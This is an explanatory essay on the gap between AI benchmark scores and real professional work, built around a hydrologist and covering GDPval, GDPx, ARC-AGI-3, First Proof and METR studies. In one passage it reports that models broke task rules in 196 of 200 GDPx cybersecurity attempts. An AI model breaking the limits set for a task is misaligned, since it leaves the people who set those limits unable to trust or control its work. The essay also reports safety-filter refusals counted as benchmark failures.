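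Results from newer models overturned much of this within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, outperforms the median human player on average and occasionally matches the best. The human figures come from 13 people, who could spend up to 60 hours on the game under similar conditions.

Astra's first results relied heavily on one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same strategy. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure broader learning, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

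A model may score highly because it was good at the game from the start rather than because it learned by playing, so Epoch AI compares its score after eight practice playthroughs with its score without practice. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. The models' parameters do not change during the test, so any improvement has to come from notes and summaries of earlier play.

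Part of the early failure came from the set-up. When a model's history grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Doing this earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, also concluded that the set-up held back the models' learning. But in July, Epoch AI had tried other agent software and let the models run code, and saw no significant improvement. That result and the weak effect of the first strategy guide suggest that the models themselves were the main cause.

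The October gains are about as large as the effect of changing the compaction setting, and Epoch AI now repeats its larger experiments only five times. The hydrologist has some reason to keep a file of corrections for the model to read before each job, but the benefit varies from model to model, so she should check whether later analyses improve.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people could solve every one. A model's score depends on the levels it completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people. R&D World reported that the best model scored 0.50% at launch.

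In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of its own model's poor result to ARC Prize's testing software. The software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. As the record grew, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

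OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect itself. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on non-public games was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which passes on only the notes a model saves, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's own compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
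|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |

The effort level made a large difference when Astra repeatedly lost its reasoning, but almost none when it retained it. Retaining the reasoning was also cheaper, with the maximum-effort run costing about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

The Standard harness score is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, which is how ARC Prize uses it. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets, since OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its own products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but not software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

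The set-up does not explain all of the improvement since the launch, because Astra scored far above the models of a few months earlier even in the Standard harness. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The early finding that models could barely play these games no longer holds.

The rules and goals of each game were new to Astra, but the type of game may not have been. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, and a developer could train a model on others like them. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A hydrologist cannot quickly reset an aquifer to try a different pumping rate.

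### New facts in the documents supplied

Much professional work depends on facts in documents that a model has never seen, such as a site history or a regulator's guidance. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from such material. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 collections of text, and each collection contains everything needed for its tasks. In one, a model has to decide cases under the laws of an invented country. In another, it has to turn an operator's requests into commands for a drone delivery system, using the system's manual.

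Specialists invented the new material, altered real facts and definitions, or chose recent or obscure publications. To check that models did not already know the material, the researchers gave a model the tasks without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1% of them. This is more direct evidence of unfamiliarity than a count of public code projects, because it measures what a model can do without the new information.

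With the documents, the ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on the tasks most like interpreting a pumping test, which required a model to find patterns in experimental data or work within a simulated system.

The models often ignored information in the documents, and they sometimes lost track of long texts or didn't follow instructions. The documents contained all the necessary information, so these are faults in the models. But the models could score low even if most of each answer was right, because an answer had to meet every criterion on the task's checklist. The average checklist has 16.6 criteria. A model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only about 24% of its answers.

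The study dates from February 2026, and its best model is several versions behind the current ones. Scores changed quickly on the two game benchmarks, so the 23.7% is a poor estimate of what a model can do at the end of the year. But a model may still fail to use the facts and rules in a document it has been given, so a hydrologist who uploads a report on the local limestone still has to check that the model used it.

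### Problems from unpublished research

First Proof tests models on mathematics that its contributors have solved in their own research but not yet published. In the informal first round, in February 2026, publicly available models offered proofs of all ten problems, but the organisers found only two of the proofs correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The Harvard Mathematics Department says that all entrants together solved at least six. Nobody formally graded the entries, and it was sometimes unclear how much human mathematicians had helped.

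*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves. Each of the four systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two specialists read each proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was essentially correct or needed only minor revisions.

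The organisers had first tried the problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and no model had solved any of the final ten. The set therefore leans towards problems that are hard for models, as Humanity's Last Exam does. A month later, the teams solved most of them using longer runs, different models and their own software.

The statements and their proofs were new, but the definitions and many of the methods had already been published. The systems tended to do best where a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's proof of an earlier one, and several of the solutions borrowed its wording without citing it. On a problem in another branch of geometry, no system made substantial progress. There was also some evidence of new methods, as one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed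 from the human proof and impressed the referees.

The referees repeatedly noticed that the proofs explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones. Some proofs cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. A pumping-test report with the same fault might document every unit conversion and then assert in half a sentence that the water-bearing layer is sealed above and below. A hydrologist reviewing it should look most closely at the steps the model justifies least.

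Scores rose again in the third round. First Proof (2026) reports in its October results that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten new problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, software from an academic team, solved nine for $1,888. Each total was two higher than the corresponding total in June, though the problems were different and ten is a small sample. Together, the five systems solved all ten. ProofCouncil calls Astra many times, which suggests that Astra could solve some of the problems it missed alone if it were used in a better set-up. But ProofCouncil also calls models from Anthropic and Google, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows, and they may have contributed.

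The fifth system used Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI that anyone can download. Every proof it submitted contained major errors, and reviewers generally considered it less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025. That puts it at least ten months behind closed models. Epoch AI had measured a gap of about four months between downloadable and closed models on general benchmarks. Kimi K3 ran in a different team's software, which may explain part of the gap. Its predecessor, K2.5, had also fallen much further behind in the esoteric languages than on SWE-bench Verified. Two results from one company don't establish a rule, but they are a reason to test a cheaper model on unfamiliar work before relying on its benchmark scores.

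In the third round, graders also marked citations and writing separately from correctness. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and about a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average marks for writing. A mathematician using these solutions would still have had to find the missing sources and rewrite some proofs before submitting them to a journal.

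## From well-posed expert questions to professional work

A First Proof problem is new to the model, but the mathematician who contributed it has already decided what to prove and defined the terms. Most professional work starts with less of this settled. Suppose a town clerk emails the hydrologist to ask whether the east well can supply a fifth more water next summer. She has to find the relevant facts in old test reports, a folder of spreadsheets and a neighbouring farm's pumping licence. She also has to agree with the town on what "can supply" means, since the well might deliver the extra water and still dry out a stream. Nobody has a correct answer to compare hers with, so she must judge when she has checked enough, and she may have more work to do if the council returns her report with questions.

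Any of these differences could lower a model's success rate, and together they account for most of D − C, the effect of moving from posed questions to jobs. Researchers have tested all of them since 2025, but few tests change only one thing at a time.

### Tasks that come with their facts

The best-known test of professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid occupations done mostly on a computer, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering but not hydrology. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average, and some come with as many as 38 reference files. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* mentions simpler tasks, such as a reply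 to a dissatisfied customer and a table layout for a spring vendor fair.

No answer key could cover work like this, so experts compare deliverables instead. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the occupation sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

Scores rose quickly. At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% and GPT-5 had 38.8%. (TechRadar calls these wins, but they appear to include ties.) Less than three months later, OpenAI claimed 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, as Buntz (2025) reports in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% by April 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Mint's comparison also shows how three models with nearly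 identical scores on expert questions did on this work:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | FrontierMath Tier 4 (%) | GDPval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 35.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 22.9 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 16.7 | 67.3 |

The three models are within 0.7 points of each other on GPQA Diamond and 17.6 points apart on GDPval, where the order is reversed. Someone choosing a model for office work by its GPQA Diamond score would have picked the one with the lowest GDPval score. FrontierMath puts the three in the same order as GDPval, perhaps because it was still hard enough to separate them. But GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (39.6%) and lower on GDPval (82.3%). Four models are too few to show whether results on hard expert problems generally carry over to office work.

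A GDPval score of 85% does not mean that 85% of the work is good enough to use. The expert says which deliverable is better, and both may be poor, or the model's may be better written and contain one dangerous error. Experts also disagree. According to Under30CEO, a business website, two human graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader independently picks the truly better deliverable with probability q, then

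q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would therefore win only about 82% of comparisons. This is not a strict limit, because ties count in the model's favour and graders probably agree more often when one deliverable is clearly better. It does mean that a lead of a few points between models in the eighties is hard to interpret.

Newer versions of the test have moved away from comparing models with people. On GDPval-AA v2, a variant that uses a different scale, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,735, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. If the scale follows the standard Elo formula for chess ratings, a 111-point lead means graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 65% of the time. These numbers don't measure how often a professional would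 accept the work.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) sorted GDPval's tasks into 19 business departments, such as engineering and marketing. It compared the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on each department's tasks with the growth in that department's use of OpenAI's most advanced models. The correlation was 0.34, but with only 19 departments, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Usage is also an indirect measure of quality, because a department may send a model more work for reasons unrelated to how good the results are.

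### Facts the model has to find

GDPval's instructions contain the context a task requires. The tasks also involve no unclear requirements or discussion with colleagues and clients, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that this makes GDPval inadequate for current models, which can search files and run programs for hours. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, released GDPx in November 2026 as a replacement, with 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance, biology, chip design and materials science.

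In the finance tasks, for example, the model works inside a simulated private equity deal where a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. Under30CEO reports that the model has to find what it needs among roughly 2,000 files. The model tries each task three times, with a default limit of eight hours. The score is the average success rate per attempt, with every domain counting equally.

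On SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 therefore averaged about 14.7% over the other nine domains (12.0 × 11/9).

The same source reports that Opus 5.5 costs an average of $51.41 per task. At a 12% success rate, that is very roughly $430 per success, excluding the cost of having a professional check which attempts succeeded.

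Having to search for facts can greatly lower a model's success rate, even when the model is good at the rest of the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does a task correctly 85% of the time when it has all the facts. If the task depends on eight facts in different files, and the model finds each one 90% of the time, it will find all eight in 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of attempts. Its overall success rate is then 0.43 × 85%, or about 37%.

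However, the gap between 85% on GDPval and 12% on GDPx does not measure this effect, because GDPx tasks are also harder and require the model to meet a fixed standard rather than match one person's work. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that leading models could solve less than 20% of the time, so a low score at launch partly resulted from how they chose the tasks, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI developers, according to Tamindir, and they benefit if buyers believe models still have a lot to learn.

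A narrower benchmark, by the data company Surge AI, comes closer to isolating the problem. According to Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* page, it has 100 tasks based on professional documents, including manuals, blueprints, wiring diagrams and technical notes. The model is given the right document but must find the relevant facts and avoid plausible but wrong details. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, the best model, Gemini 4 Neon, meets every criterion on 33.4% of the tasks. The strict marking lowers this figure, but the result is still relevant to the hydrologist, because her old test reports and scanned drilling logs are much the same type of document. She could avoid part of the difficulty by picking out the relevant pages herself, though that is often a large share of the work.

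### Goals that are still open

A research question leaves the goal partly open, because someone has to decide which experiments would answer it and what conclusion the results support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

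Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may prefer their own method. The study is still useful because it separates two parts of a job that a single score would combine. For the hydrologist, the engineering is building and running a computer model of the aquifer. An agent that does this well might still simulate an average summer when the town is worried about a drought.

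A job also comes with limits on how to do it. In GDPx's alignment domain, which tests whether models behave as intended, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, according to Tamindir. In tests of this kind, following the rules often makes the goal harder to reach, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. But a benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss these violations. A hydrologist who tells an agent not to alter the original field records needs to know that it left them alone, even if the final figure is right.

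### Passing a test and satisfying a reviewer

In software, we can compare an automatic check with a professional's judgement directly, because both can be applied to the same code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) makes this comparison for SWE-bench Verified. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers are the programmers who decide whether to merge (accept) it.

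Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from the second half of 2025). Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict in a study, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%.

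Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, and they rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the problem.

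This is the cleanest of the comparisons because different judges assess the same code. Part of the gap may come from lax tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. The main reservation, which METR itself raises, is that the models had only one try. A human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and send a better version, so the study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

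The hydrologist's regulator is a similar kind of reviewer. A program could check whether a report's figure for the aquifer is within 10% of a known value, but the regulator will also want to see why she left out the second afternoon's readings.

### Whole projects

Most tests, including many with professional tasks, still cover only a manageable piece of a job. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. AI agents received the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compared the result with the freelancer's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

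When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects to that standard, or 2.5%. Much of the other work was poor or incomplete, and some of the files did not open. Many of the projects call for video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models have been trained less to produce than text. For that reason, and because the agents are from 2025, the 2.5% is a poor estimate of how a model from late 2026 would do on a written groundwater report. The figure is useful as a contrast with GDPval, where models of the same period matched or beat professionals in nearly half the comparisons.

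Epoch AI mentions a test with even fewer boundaries, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. The work has no fixed end, and a mistake in one week's orders carries over into the next. One café cannot provide a success rate, and Epoch AI expects such tests to take the form of repeated case studies. Its polling also suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task rather than for whole jobs.

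### Work that depends on other people

In many jobs, one person gives a model the facts and another acts on its answer. Two randomised trials measured the results of this arrangement.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave doctor-written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

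Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that the models' knowledge was lost at two points. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. When a chatbot did mention one, users often did not include it in their final answer, in many cases because the chatbot had suggested several conditions and they could not tell which one mattered. A medical exam question avoids both problems, since it states the relevant symptoms and nobody has to act on the answer.

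*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Of these, 77 could use leading mid-2025 language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

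So few people finished that this comparison could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The individual tasks are more informative. People with models did better on four of the five, and they succeeded at growing cells 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for people without models, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful gain or a small loss. They do rule out the simplest inference from benchmarks, that a novice using a model that scores like an expert will perform like an expert.

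Neither trial tested the models of late 2026, which may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Epoch AI wrote in August that models did not yet seem able to guide a less-skilled technician through the repair of a factory machine, though this was an impression and not a test result. The participants in both trials were also beginners. The hydrologist knows which symptoms of a failing well to report and would notice absurd advice, so she should lose less than they did. Her field technician may lack that knowledge. If he asks a model why the water level is jumping and does not mention that he moved the sensor that morning, the model is unlikely to explain it correctly.

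### What an average over a profession hides

Even a benchmark built for one profession may contain very little of a particular specialist's work. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, used OpenAI's own classification of the conversations to identify the 332 that concern mental health. That classification agreed with human reviewers 99% of the time.

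On a sample of 500 conversations, AI systems' mental health scores ranged from 3.4 points below their overall scores to 4.7 points above. These differences are modest and may be partly due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that the overall scores are misleading. The benchmark's make-up is a more serious problem, because postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of the mental health conversations, suicidal crisis for 4.5%, eating disorders for 1.5% and psychosis for 0.9%.

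That is about 89 conversations on postpartum depression and three on psychosis. If a system went from full marks to zero on all three psychosis conversations, its mental health score would fall by 0.9 points and its overall score by 0.06, changes too small for a psychiatrist to notice. Mental health makes up 6.6% of HealthBench, so a system that did 30 points worse on it than on everything else would lose only two points overall.

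The analysis recommends that benchmarks report results for each domain, say how many cases of each type they contain, and compare models with human experts. GDPx does publish scores by domain, and they vary widely. In early November, Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new overall leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, is bad at software engineering. But 206 tasks in 11 domains averages only about 19 per domain, which is not many for judging a profession, let alone a specialty within it.

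A benchmark called "earth science" or even "hydrology" could have the same fault for the hydrologist. If 90% of its questions were about rivers, a model could score well without being able to analyse a pumping test.

### How far low scores understate the models

There are several good arguments that the models are better than these scores suggest, and the most obvious concerns refusals. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Without those three domains, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first in the November results. Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology because its filters are weaker. Refusals should count for a biologist, who cannot use a model that declines the work, but someone in an unaffected field learns more from the scores without those domains. Groundwater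 is mostly a harmless subject, though a report on a site contaminated with toxic chemicals might occasionally trigger a filter.

Grading matters too. GDPx normally marks finance and legal tasks as right or wrong, so a model that got nine-tenths of a contract analysis right would score the same as one that produced nothing. In their November update, Kan and colleagues added a leaderboard with partial marks to get more information from those two domains. Partial marks are the better measure for a professional who intends to finish the work herself, but they are less useful to someone who wants to delegate it, since finding the missing tenth can mean redoing the whole analysis.

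The harness is a weaker explanation here than it was for ARC-AGI-3. Where possible, GDPx ran models in their developers' own agent software, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra, which customers can also use. An eight-hour limit is also generous for a system that reads and writes much faster than a person. The harness is a stronger explanation for the results of METR's study, where the models could not respond to comments, and of the Oxford trial, where better instructions might have made the chatbots ask about missing symptoms.

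The strongest argument is how fast models are improving. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on GDPx by 26 November, twice GPT-6 Astra's score at the start of the month, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%. On GDPval, the best score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months. Low scores on professional work therefore go out of date quickly, and the hydrologist should not treat a 2025 result as a limit on what a current model can do.

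However, a model can improve quickly on a benchmark without improving as quickly on all the work the benchmark represents. Some of the gain may come from training data that developers buy for fields such as law and finance, and that data may do little to improve results in hydrology. METR's result also points to this gap, since approval by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores. The best model scores 19.3%, so it still fails about four out of five attempts on tasks of this difficulty.

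### Which jobs are likely to fall short

The evidence is best for two features of a job that make a model do worse than its scores on expert questions suggest. One is a reviewer whose standards go beyond what a program can check, as METR found by having reviewers and automated tests judge the same code. The other is dependence on a person to describe the problem or carry out the advice. The Oxford trial, which randomised its participants, found a large loss in performance from this. Both studies used models that are now old, so the size of the loss may have changed, but a better score on expert questions would not by itself remove either cause.

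The evidence that scattered facts and open goals matter is more tentative. GDPx and GDP.pdf both suggest that models have trouble finding what they need in professional files, but neither compares the same task with and without the search. The evidence on open goals comes from two research questions. The effect of length is the hardest to judge, because long jobs usually have all the other features too. A long job with a precise specification can go well, as when Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program that would have taken an engineer weeks.

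The hydrologist can use these features to sort her own work. When she has a clean drawdown table, has chosen the formula and can check the result against a second well, the job is still close to an expert question, and a high score on GPQA Diamond is some reason to expect the model to do well. The clerk's request about the east well has every feature associated with weaker performance, but she could divide the work. She could settle the goal with the town, gather the records and make the judgement about the stream herself, and have the model do the calculations and write a first draft of the report, since those parts are most like the tests it does well on.

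## How well people guess where a model will succeed

To divide work with a model, the hydrologist has to predict which parts it will do well. Few people run a formal test first. Most try a few questions and judge from the answers how the model will do on other tasks. She might ask a chatbot what a leaky aquifer is, get a clear and correct answer, and then trust it to interpret a drawdown curve from one.

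### From one answer to the next

When people see a model's answer to one question, they form a belief about whether it will answer another correctly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the "human generalization function".

The researchers ran an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

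For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers weighted the survey towards pairs that were likely to prompt a revision. The revisions followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model trained on the earlier judgements, predicted whether people would revise an estimate, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right.

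People's guesses about where a model will succeed can be predictable but wrong. In one example, Llama 2 correctly tracked a player's position through a series of swaps in an imaginary football team, but failed an almost identical problem. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the other problem.

Misjudging where a model will succeed can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. She sees the weaker model's limits, gives it only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers. The stronger model seems good at mathematics in general, so she gives it all 30 questions and gets 20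 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she is better off with the weaker model.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. If b is the believed chance that the model will answer a question correctly, the score for that question is

b if the model is right, or α(1 − b) if it is wrong

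A larger α puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. After the researchers scaled the results to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 99% (0.392).

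That difference is small and may be due to chance, since each score comes from only 500 pairs of questions. The low scores of all eight models matter more. At the 99% threshold, a model's score is close to the average chance of failure that people assigned to the questions it got wrong. By this estimate, people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of success on questions it then failed.

The study's models date from 2023, and its participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer. Someone who uses a current model every day may guess better. The researchers released their survey data, so others can repeat the comparison with newer models.

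### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did consulting tasks. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it. The paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

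About half the consultants did 18 small tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could help with this kind of work. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and scored more than 30% higher on quality.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given all the material. Among consultants without GPT-4, 84.5% gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the guidance. The difference between the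 last two groups may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the guidance helped.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm a "jagged technological frontier". It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, even within the same job. For example, the drawdown table from a pumping test might look complete while the field notebook records that a neighbour's well started up that afternoon. A model could analyse the table correctly but miss the note, even though a hydrologist would probably consider reading the notebook the easy part.

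The researchers chose the brand task because GPT-4 did badly at it, so the experiment cannot show how much of a consultant's ordinary work GPT-4 would do badly. A current model might solve that task. The researchers also didn't ask the consultants to predict where GPT-4 would fail, so the results show the harm from relying on it for an unsuitable task, but not how often people do so. The consultants were skilled, the work was familiar and their bonuses could depend on the result, yet many still accepted a wrong answer.

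### How much time people think they save

People also misjudge how much a model has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

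The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast before the study | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers' estimate is well outside that range. Each programmer had done about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and this had barely changed their minds.

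METR (2025) worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that the slowdown may have ended. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

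METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than the trial measured, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

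The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The gap between perceived and measured time may have lasted longer than the slowdown, but the second trial's published results do not compare the two times.

People may be able to partly tell where a model will help more, even if they misjudge by how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the later data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The programmers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. This is weak evidence because it is one blogger's analysis of data with the selection problems METR described.

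The median participant in METR's May 2026 survey believed AI had tripled their speed (METR, 2026). Participants gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for the increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the gap found earlier between perceived and measured gains. METR sees reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as reported. The hydrologist should be equally careful with a colleague's claim that a chatbot has halved the time he spends on reports.

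### Users who saw less progress than the benchmarks

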